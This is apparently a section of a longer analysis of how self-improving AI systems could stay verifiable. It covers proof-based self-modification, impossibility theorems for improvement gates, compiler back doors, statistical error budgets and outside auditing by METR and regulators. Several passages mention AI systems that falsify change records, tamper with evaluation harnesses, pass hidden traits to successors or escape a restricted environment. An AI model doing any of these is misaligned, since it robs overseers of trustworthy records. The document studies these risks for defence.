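Hashes, replays and hidden tests check a change that a system has proposed or made. In its strong form, recursive verifiability also covers changes nobody has thought of yet. Logicians have studied guarantees of this kind for decades and have proved some of them impossible.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest design for a self-improving program comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with two pieces of software, one that deals with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the environment and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. It generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs until it proves a theorem of this form:

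utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of not switching now

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes every better rewrite it might still find. A proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search. The left-hand side includes the effects of all later rewrites, so one proof covers them too. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which allows any change that provably doesn't make things worse. This condition is close to R6, with utility in place of reproducibility.

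The guarantee depends on the axioms being consistent and true. The machine also has to pass up every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install. But nobody has written axioms that would let a machine prove that a new data filter will improve a large language model.

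The search is also extremely slow. It tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber shows that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but that result ignores constant factors, including this factor of 10²⁰. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical systems have replaced such proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

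### The Löbian obstacle

A deeper problem arises when the successor also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. A wants to build a faster agent, B, that also acts only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.

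1. A can't predict each of B's actions, because B will find proofs that A hasn't found.
2. So A has to argue in general terms that B will act only if T proves the action safe, and that the action will therefore be safe.
3. The last step assumes that whatever T proves is true.
4. A reasons in T, so T has to prove this assumption about itself.
5. Löb's theorem rules that out. If T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X.

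If T could prove the assumption for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove the assumption for every statement, so A can't approve B, even though B follows exactly the same rule as A.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence about itself. Let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then X." If T proves S, then T can also prove that it does, by checking the proof, so T proves X. T can formalize this argument, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves X." Suppose T also proves "if T proves X, then X." Then T proves "if T proves S, then X", which is S, and therefore T proves X. A version of the theorem also holds for provers with limited time and memory, so the obstacle applies beyond idealized machines.

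MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents later work by Fallenstein and Soares on making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. There are several partial ways around the obstacle:

- A can use a stronger system than B. If A's axioms include "whatever T proves is true", A can approve a B that uses T. But B then needs a successor with a system weaker than T, so an agent that starts with 100 levels of strength can have only 100 generations of successors.
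- A can check only that B follows the rule. A confirms that B acts on proofs in T and builds only agents that do the same. This avoids Löb's theorem, but A no longer has a proof that B's actions are safe, and no later version may adopt a better formal system.
- A can read each of B's proofs before B acts. A proof in T convinces A as well, so A doesn't need any general trust in T. But B can then do only what A has time to check.
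- The agents can reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them, but the known results need strong assumptions.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. It proves that an agent which chooses its whole plan at the start never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, if success depends only on the agent's outward behavior. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes every decision at once never has to trust a later version of itself. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they also have to assume that its separate decisions fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

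The assumption about outward behavior seems to fail for a harness that rewards fast kernels, because the reward depends on how the system computes and not only on its answers.

### What no checker can decide

A behavioral property depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program whether the program has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

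Suppose a system writes new training code that also runs an unrelated program, X, one step per training step. If X ever finishes, the code adds the current time to one of the weights, so training is reproducible only if X never finishes. A checker that could always decide whether training code was reproducible could therefore decide whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The difficulty comes from allowing training to continue forever. If the run lasts 80,000 steps, the checker can run X for 80,000 steps and see whether it finishes.

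*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to improvement. It defines a "gate" as a program that always either accepts or rejects a proposed change. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. The paper proves that no gate can be both sound and complete.

The proof constructs a change that defeats the gate. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a better program would output 1. The proposed program runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the proposed program, it outputs 0 and is no better than the current one. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

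Moser and colleagues show that a gate fails in the same way even if it only has to find one good change in a list that contains one, or if it uses randomness and errs at most a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code may stop a system from building the troublesome change, but the change still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, though that doesn't mean people would decide correctly.

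Either guarantee is easy to get without the other. A gate that rejects every change is sound. A more useful sound gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

Both guarantees hold again if the gate evaluates programs by what they do within a time limit and considers a limited number of candidates, because it can then try them all. The troublesome program would have to run the gate within the time limit, but the gate takes longer than that. These three main theorems have been checked with the proof checker Lean.

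A time limit can also hide lost abilities. Imagine a program that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly, so its benchmark score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that was perfect by the benchmark's standard would have accepted every update. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally rerunning the tests with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

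### Do these limits apply to recursive verifiability?

Hatta connects R6 to tiling agents and to "reflective stability", the question of whether a system would keep its own design after thinking about it. The connection is weaker than it looks if the checking happens outside the system.

Replaying a finished run is a finite computation. The record gives the number of steps, so the verifier can repeat them and compare hashes. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the question is about one run and not about everything the code could do. An outside verifier also avoids the Löbian obstacle. It checks each run after the run has finished, much as agent A could read each of B's proofs, so it never has to trust a successor's future reasoning.

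R6 is also weaker than what the impossibility theorems rule out, because it doesn't require the verifier to accept every good change. A verifier may reject anything whose reproducibility it can't establish. A developer can go further by restricting where training code runs. If the environment has no clock, adds numbers in a fixed order and draws random numbers from a declared formula, every program that runs there gives repeatable results. The code in the example above could still run X, but it couldn't read the time. The gate then only has to confirm that the new code runs inside the environment. For reproducibility, this would meet even the strong form of R6, as long as the environment has no flaws and the system can't escape it.

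Without an environment that guarantees reproducibility, replaying one run doesn't show that the same code will be reproducible next time. The code might read the clock only on certain inputs or after a certain date.

A run can also be deterministic, and so repeatable in principle, but too expensive to repeat. If each new version used ten times as much computing as the last and the outside auditors' budget stayed the same, they would soon be unable to check complete runs.

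R6 also covers auditability, which is harder to define mathematically. A program can check that a log entry has all its fields and that the hashes match, but it can't reliably tell whether the stated reason for a change is the real one.

Finally, the restricted environment will itself need changes, for instance to support a new chip. If the self-improving system approves them, it is judging changes to the thing its own guarantee depends on, and the problems of self-reference return. The theorems are therefore a serious obstacle to a system that can rewrite everything, including its verifier, and still guarantee by its own reasoning that it will stay verifiable, but a much smaller obstacle if some fixed part of the system is outside its control.

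### A back door that survives a clean rebuild

Even a perfect rule for changes preserves only the properties the first version had. If the starting system contains a back door, every later version can inherit it.

Ken Thompson described the classic case in a 1984 lecture. A compiler turns source code into a file that a computer can run, and compilers are usually compiled with earlier versions of themselves. An attacker alters a compiler so that it does two extra things. When it compiles the login program, it adds a back door. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code, and the alterations will still pass to each new version.

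Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* recounts that Thompson tried an altered compiler on a real target and could log in with full privileges and no password. The victim didn't notice, even after examining the compiled programs, because the compiler had also altered the tool used to examine them.

Rebuilding the software doesn't help if everyone uses the same compiler, because everyone gets the same back door and the hashes match. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposes a test with a second, unrelated compiler:

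1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code says, though its bits differ from the suspect's because the second compiler translates code in its own way.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler follows its source code and was built from it, the two files should be identical, because both come from compiling the same source code with a compiler that follows it. A match shows that the suspect contains only what its source code describes, unless the second compiler has a matching back door. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, so it needs investigation. The test works only if compiling is deterministic. Wheeler gives a formal proof and demonstrates the test on the TinyCC and GCC compilers and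 on a Lisp compiler.

In a mailing-list thread with the same title as the dissertation, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can reasonably include other components that help produce a program. A training pipeline has many such components, including the arithmetic library, the data loader and the program that updates the weights.

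A counterpart to Wheeler's test seems feasible for those components. The second arithmetic library that Open-1B's auditors need is one example. Other components would also need a specification that determines every bit and a second version independently written to meet it. Auditors could then train with each version and compare the weights.

Wheeler's method fails when the "compiler" is a model that writes or selects its successor's training data. Such a model could pass on a hidden trait, including the tendency to pass it on. Auditors could substitute an unrelated model and compare the two successors. But the comparison works for compilers because the source code determines what a correct compiler produces, and no specification determines which documents a model should select. Two models will select different documents even if neither has a back door, so their successors' weights will differ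 anyway.

Auditors could still compare how the two successors behave, but ordinary tests might miss the trait. A developer could also break the chain by training a new model from random weights on data that no earlier version wrote or selected. That would require a full training run and give up the earlier versions' contributions to the data.

### Small errors over many changes

Checks based on samples or test scores sometimes pass a bad change. If each of 100 changes has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For 500 changes, it is 99%. One wrong pass can be enough to end verifiability, so a low error rate per change isn't enough to preserve it over many changes.

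Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. Like REUSE, their method divides a permitted total risk among all the tests, but by a simpler rule. If δ is the permitted chance of ever keeping a change that doesn't help, the test of candidate number k may wrongly pass with a probability of at most

δ / [k(k + 1)]

These limits are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on. The kth limit is δ × [1/k − 1/(k + 1)], so the intermediate terms cancel when the limits are added, and the total never exceeds δ, however many candidates the system tries. The errors don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Failed attempts count too, since otherwise a system could keep retrying until a candidate passed by chance.

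The tests get stricter over time, but the amount of extra testing grows slowly. The table assumes a total risk of 5%. The third column uses a formula from Wu and colleagues for a 90% chance of accepting a change that improves a score by two percentage points. The last column applies the same total risk to reproducibility and gives the number of random inputs needed to test a kernel that gives irreproducible results on one input in 1,000.

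| Candidate | Permitted chance of a wrong pass | Examples for a two-point gain | Inputs for the kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 59,000 | 3,700 |
| 10th | 1 in 2,200 | 92,000 | 7,700 |
| 100th | 1 in 202,000 | 126,000 | 12,200 |
| 10,000th | 1 in 2 billion | 189,000 | 21,400 |

The ten-thousandth kernel test needs only about six times as many inputs as the first. But this calculation doesn't cover a kernel that misbehaves on only one secret input, which random testing would almost never find.

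Wu and colleagues tested their method on a program that chose settings for a numerical calculation. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, a loop that relied on a quick screening test kept at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. Their method never did, and its final results were slightly better, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. But testing every change at a fixed 5% level also kept no useless or harmful changes, and it matched their method's final results with fewer comparisons.

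In simulations with random gains and losses, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong pass from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the wrong passes it prevented were for changes that had no effect. The stricter tests also rejected some useful changes. In one setting, the system kept an average of 5.0 useful changes per run, compared with 5.4 at the fixed level. As with REUSE, this tradeoff suits an auditor better than a developer, since one change that breaks the chain can be worse for an auditor than several missed improvements.

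They also used the method to train an image classifier. The first candidate, which had a lower learning rate, was right on 3,941 test draws that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old version got right. The system kept it, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. For the second candidate, those counts were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. These decisions show that the procedure can run, but two are too few to show whether it controls errors over a long chain of changes.

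Wu and colleagues show mathematically that if each test can yield only a bounded amount of evidence, which they define precisely, the system will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs forever. With up to 512 yes-or-no observations per test, their upper limit on the expected number of accepted changes is 5% of 2⁵¹², which is too large to predict when a real system would stop.

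### Better search or a different verifier

A system's score can rise because the system has become better at finding solutions or because its verifier now accepts solutions it used to reject. An auditor needs to know which happened, because only the second changes the standard. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* separates the two by identifying which tasks have at least one solution that the system may submit and the verifier would accept.

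The paper's experiment uses small programs with eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Seven gates combine the inputs in a tree, and each gate is AND, OR or XOR. The task is to choose gates that produce the required output for every combination of inputs. A blind search needed 1,094 calls to the verifier on average, while a search that kept a record of its earlier mistakes needed 10.42. Both could solve the same 2,187 tasks, and what the verifier accepts did not change.

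Next, the paper lets the system edit all seven gates. Under the old rules, it could edit only the four gates next to the inputs, the final gate was always AND, and only 81 of the tasks had a solution. Suppose a task requires the output 1 whenever the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. On the input 1111 0000, the right half of the tree receives only zeros and outputs 0, whichever gates it contains. The final AND gate then outputs 0 instead of the required 1, so no search could have solved this task under the old rules. The task has a solution when all seven gates are editable.

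The paper proves more generally that if a new version solves a task that was out of reach before, then either the verifier accepts something it used to reject or the system can submit something it couldn't before. Such changes need closer review than improvements in search, so a log should label them separately.

An auditor has to compare which solutions the whole system accepts before and after a change, because comparing the verifier's code alone can be misleading. For example, if a developer moved a check from the verifier into the evaluation harness, the verifier would look more permissive, even though the two together would still accept exactly the same solutions.

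Running a verifier several times and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable without changing what it accepts, if the runs are independent and each is right at least two-thirds of the time. But generating many answers and submitting each until one passes gives a wrong answer more chances to get through.

### The fixed verifier and its updates

All this favors keeping the verifier outside the system's control. Wu and colleagues do this for the program that runs the tests, access to the test data and the record of the error budget. The Gödel machine, by contrast, can replace its own proof searcher.

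A fixed verifier holds every version to the same standard, so outsiders can concentrate on one program instead of judging each version's reasoning about the next. If the verifier is small, people can read it and use Wheeler's method to check the compiler that built it. The verifier still can't protect against flaws it doesn't test for.

Requiring every later change to remain verifiable also rules out some real improvements. For example, a verifier that requires reproducible arithmetic rejects a faster kernel whose results aren't reproducible, and one that supports only certain operations rejects a new kind of network that uses others, even if the network is better.

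*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives an example of a useful prohibition. A system classifies points using polynomial curves and may raise the degree of the polynomial whenever its score improves. A higher degree lets it fit more patterns, including accidental ones. If the degree can grow without limit, success on enough training examples is no longer guaranteed to carry over to new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore require every change to improve the score on separate data by a set margin and to keep the system's capacity (the range of patterns it can fit) below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. The cap preserves the guarantee but also blocks a larger model that would have worked well.

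Eventually somebody will want to change the verifier. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, that can change how it interprets them. Each change must come with a proof that programs which already worked will still give the same results, and the proof checker Lean must verify that proof before the change takes effect.

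One accepted change makes (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, or 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. The expression had no meaning before because 2 isn't a function. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that it leaves existing results unchanged. The original behavior is preserved however many changes the gate accepts. This is a small working example of the induction behind R6, though for an interpreter rather than a training pipeline.

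The system can also change the gate's policy, but only through a second gate one level up, whose own policy is subject to a third. This gives an orderly way to update a verifier, but it doesn't settle who has the final say. At some level, either the rules stay fixed or someone outside the system has to approve changes to them.

Making a verifier stricter is easier than loosening it. The developer can keep the old verifier, add a new one and require every change to pass both. The pair can't accept anything the old verifier would have rejected, and the developer can be sure of this without analyzing the new one. The developer could even let a self-improving system propose such additions. However, the pair may block useful changes, and removing the new verifier would loosen the rules again.

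An update that loosens the rules is harder, because the old verifier can't approve it by its own standard. Supporting a new chip, allowing a new operation and raising a capacity cap all loosen the rules. People outside the system, or a higher gate they control, have to decide whether to allow such updates. They could run the old and new verifiers on every change in the log, including rejected ones, and examine each case where the verdicts differ. But this comparison would miss any new weakness that no past change exploited, and a system that could read the new verifier's code might find that weakness before people do.

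## Who would check, at what cost and under what rules

Someone outside a self-improving system has to replay its training, hold the hidden tests and decide when the verifier may change. Under Hatta's R4, outside organizations run the replays. Several kinds of organization could do this work, and they would need very different access.

### Five possible checkers

| Checker | Access it needs | What it could verify | Main weakness |
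|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | It already has everything | Every step, including full reruns | Outsiders have to take its word |
| Embedded assessors | Internal records, staff, models and some computing power | Whatever the company opens to them | The company sets the limits |
| Public volunteers | Published data, code and checkpoints | Replays of a few steps each | Few developers publish all of this |
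| A government body | A legal right to demand records and enter buildings | The same as assessors, and what they were refused | It needs expert staff and a law |
| A data center trusted by rival states | The declared code, data and checkpoints | Sampled replays, without releasing the recipe | Both sides have to trust the site and its chips |

A developer that regularly reruns its own training will find missing settings and log entries before anyone else does. But a developer that wanted to hide a change would also control the check, so R4 needs someone else to run it.

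Volunteers are the cheapest outside checkers. Open-1B has about 810 stretches of training between published checkpoints, and one H100 takes about a day to replay a stretch. 810 volunteers with one H100 each could therefore check the whole run in about a day if each took a different stretch. If they picked stretches at random, they would cover only about 63% of the run, and covering 99% would take around 3,700 replays. So volunteers need a coordinator to assign the stretches. The coordinator should give each stretch to at least two people, since a volunteer can report a match without running anything. Volunteers can't replay the training of a company that keeps its data and weights private, as the leading developers do.

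### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is progressing is a useful test of what embedded assessors can find out. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, or about half a year of work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

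In a list Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

The review still had limits, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting three things publicly, including compute allocation, with outside evaluators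 monitoring the numbers.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Its table of what it couldn't describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can't check METR's conclusion against the missing evidence, so they have to rely on its reputation.

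METR disclosed the pressures it faced. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

The company could make redactions more acceptable by publishing a hash of the unredacted report, with random text added so that nobody could guess short redacted passages and check the guesses against the hash. If the full report came out later, anyone could confirm that it was the version METR had written. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Congress could use the hash to check whether it had received the original.

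### The dispute over a factor of two

METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic was about a threshold in the company's safety policy. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in its capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

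Anthropic's public Risk Report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version, which METR could read, expressed less certainty. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

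METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and didn't see the redacted material, concludes from the published report that Anthropic has now crossed that threshold. Anthropic's stock-market filing says only that the company "may imminently meet" it.

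Even with perfect logs and exact replay, an auditor who reproduced every benchmark score would still have had to decide which earlier period was the right comparison and how much of the speed-up came from AI. Access did let an outsider compare a company's public summary with its private one.

Anthropic's February Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey about whether its model could automate research. In its review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that readers of the published report had no way to find. METR also judged the report's evidence inadequate to support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

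### What this access could confirm about a self-modification

METR used its access to study the pace of progress, but the same kind of access would give auditors part of what they need to check a chain of self-modifications.

| Claim about a change | What records and interviews can show | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains every retained change | Mismatches with other records, such as the cluster's job schedule | A logger that the developer's AI can't edit |
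| A particular model wrote the change | A stored prompt and output | That model, to run the prompt again |
| The declared code and data produced the new weights | Hashes that link up from entry to entry | Chips and checkpoints, to replay some steps |
| The new version earned its score | A published score that matches the internal one | The harness and the hidden tests, to run them again |
| A person approved the change for the stated reason | Notes from the time, and what the reviewer remembers | Nothing that a computer can supply |

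Without access to the models, an assessor is limited to the middle column. Those checks can catch careless companies and some dishonest ones, because it is hard to fake consistent records across several departments. They would miss an AI system that falsified the records before anyone saw them, since the staff would sincerely repeat what they had read.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On October 15, Anthropic gave a METR team deeper access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and workspace and kept the right to require certain redactions. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors can, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. METR can therefore replay a training step only if Anthropic's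 risk assessors could do so too.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. It states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

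OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of these arrangements that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. If only one team could have made a finding, and nobody else may see the evidence, an error is hard to correct. For the same reason, Hatta would ask for more than one outside organization under R4, and the organizations' published hashes would show whether they agreed.

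Assessors can also test the tools that monitor the system. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, each had one employee spend three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live system, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A logger for self-modifications would need the same testing, repeated after every update.

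### What the openness standards require

Hatta reviews two voluntary standards that define what a developer has to release for its AI to count as open. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, requires the code used to train and run the system, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The data themselves can stay private. The Software Freedom Conservancy objects that an equivalent dataset isn't the original, so nobody can reproduce how the developer built the system.

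The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. The highest requires 17 components, including the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. This is the closest existing standard to Hatta's requirements. But Hatta points out that even releasing all 17 doesn't guarantee that someone who rebuilds the model will get a bit-for-bit identical copy.

Neither standard is designed for a system that changes itself. Both describe a release, while R5 and R6 concern everything that led to it. If an earlier version selected the training data, a developer could publish the data and the final checkpoints and still leave out the model that made the selection. OpenMDW, the license issued alongside the framework, is also permissive. It does not require someone who lets an open model improve itself to release the result, so the openness can end after one generation.

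### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has stricter rules on records. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep up-to-date technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover how they obtained and selected the data. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The European Commission may also request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026.

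A recital to the EU AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible systemic risk. The accompanying code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, lists the ability to self-improve and to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. Both texts treat self-improvement as a risk to assess, but neither calls for a record of each self-modification. Even an accurate description of the training process may not be enough for anyone to repeat it.

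California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, release a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They can keep their training code and data secret. A system could make hundreds of changes to itself inside the company before a deployment required the next public report.

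California's law has a sensible rule on redaction. A company that removes trade secrets from a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had to negotiate for something similar.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. This requirement is closer to Hatta's idea than anything in California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law and that it would take effect in January 2027.

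In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the largest models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data, weights and details of the training on request. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes a system's capacity to modify its own functions in ways that could escape human control. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

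The European law and the American bill could give a government much of the necessary evidence. But neither they nor the state laws require a developer to log every change that its AI makes to its own training, or to keep training repeatable after such a change. An official with a legal right to the code could therefore find that it no longer reproduces the model.

### Cost, and who can afford it

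Hatta's R7 addresses the objection that checking would cost too much by starting with small models and letting checkers rebuild samples. If three laboratories each retrained a model in full, they would add about 300% to the cost of the original run, compared with about 3% if each replayed 1% of the steps.

But sampling does not reduce the overhead of making training repeatable, which the developer incurs on every step. If reproducible arithmetic adds 12% to training time, the three samples bring the total to about 15% above an ordinary run. With software like Open-1B's, the total is nearly seven times that of an ordinary run, and the audit accounts for very little of it. R7 therefore depends mostly on progress in reproducible arithmetic.

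The laws also target much larger models than the ones Hatta starts with. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The EU's threshold is about 2,600 times higher and California's about 26,000 times higher. The laws exempt small models because large ones are thought to be the dangerous ones, while Hatta starts with small models because nobody can yet verify large ones this way. Both choices are reasonable, but for now they leave large models without recursive verifiability, even though it would matter most there. A regulator could begin to close this gap by requiring full replay of large models' short fine-tuning runs, which take much less computation to repeat than the original training.

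Critics can fairly object that fixed costs favor big companies. Hatta cites Widder, West and Whittaker, who argue that even "open" AI tends to strengthen the firms that own the computing power. A startup that trains one model a year may struggle to pay for storage, slower training and outside auditors, while Anthropic could easily afford them. Revenue-based thresholds help, and so would public software libraries for reproducible arithmetic, owned by no single firm. Many small developers would pay very little, because their systems edit agent code around a model that someone else trained, and those edits are cheap to log and replay.

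People to do the checking may be scarcer than chips. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it used half a year of staff time to answer one broad question about one company. Following a chain of self-modifications would require continuous work at several companies at once.

### Trade secrets and theft

A rival with enough chips could use the complete list of inputs that R1 demands to build the same model, so developers have a strong commercial reason to refuse to provide it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting details that were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His defense is partly a safety argument, because anyone who worries about a race between developers has some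 reason to want the fastest methods kept secret.

Verification doesn't require publication, though. An assessor can replay steps inside the company and publish only whether the hashes matched. Zero-knowledge proofs would also hide the recipe from the assessor, if they ever become fast enough. In METR's case, the hard part was sharing why the evidence pointed to one conclusion and not another. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A matching hash has only one interpretation, so redaction should weaken replay results less than it weakens expert judgments.

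Each outside checker gives attackers another place to steal from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organization that held the training recipes of two leading developers would attract more serious attackers. Keeping the evidence on the developer's premises reduces this risk, but the assessors then have to trust the developer's machines.

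### More changes than people can read

At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code, and the staff already can't read everything their agents produce. Outside reviewers would be further behind. If a system kept 200 changes a day and each took half an hour to review, checking them all would require at least 13 full-time reviewers.

Software can do the mechanical checks without human reviewers. People still need to judge whether a change makes sense, but AI reviewers can narrow down which changes people read. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes tamper with the harness. An AI auditor as accurate as the best one in Wang, Zhang and Shao's localization test would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 92 harmless changes. People would then read about 100 changes instead of 1,000, and would probably miss the one harmful change that the auditor didn't flag.

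That helps, but one missed change can break the chain. The reviewer might also miss the same problems as the system it reviews, especially if both come from the same company or one helped train the other. In October, METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehavior and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure. A reviewer from another developer would be safer, though it would have to read the first developer's secrets.

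The other option is to limit how many changes the system may keep per day. Developers won't like this, since it gives up part of the speed that makes self-improvement attractive, but it is the only measure here that guarantees the reviewers won't fall behind.

### Developers who refuse, and rival states

METR needed Anthropic's consent for everything it did there, and the dropped check on computing power shows how easily a company can withdraw part of that consent. Other companies may not consent at all, as when Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. A law can compel companies in its jurisdiction, and large customers could refuse to buy unaudited systems, but neither has much effect on a developer in a rival country.

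Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If Anthropic is sincere, better verification would remove one obstacle to a slowdown. The outlet thinks such a pause is obviously not going to happen.

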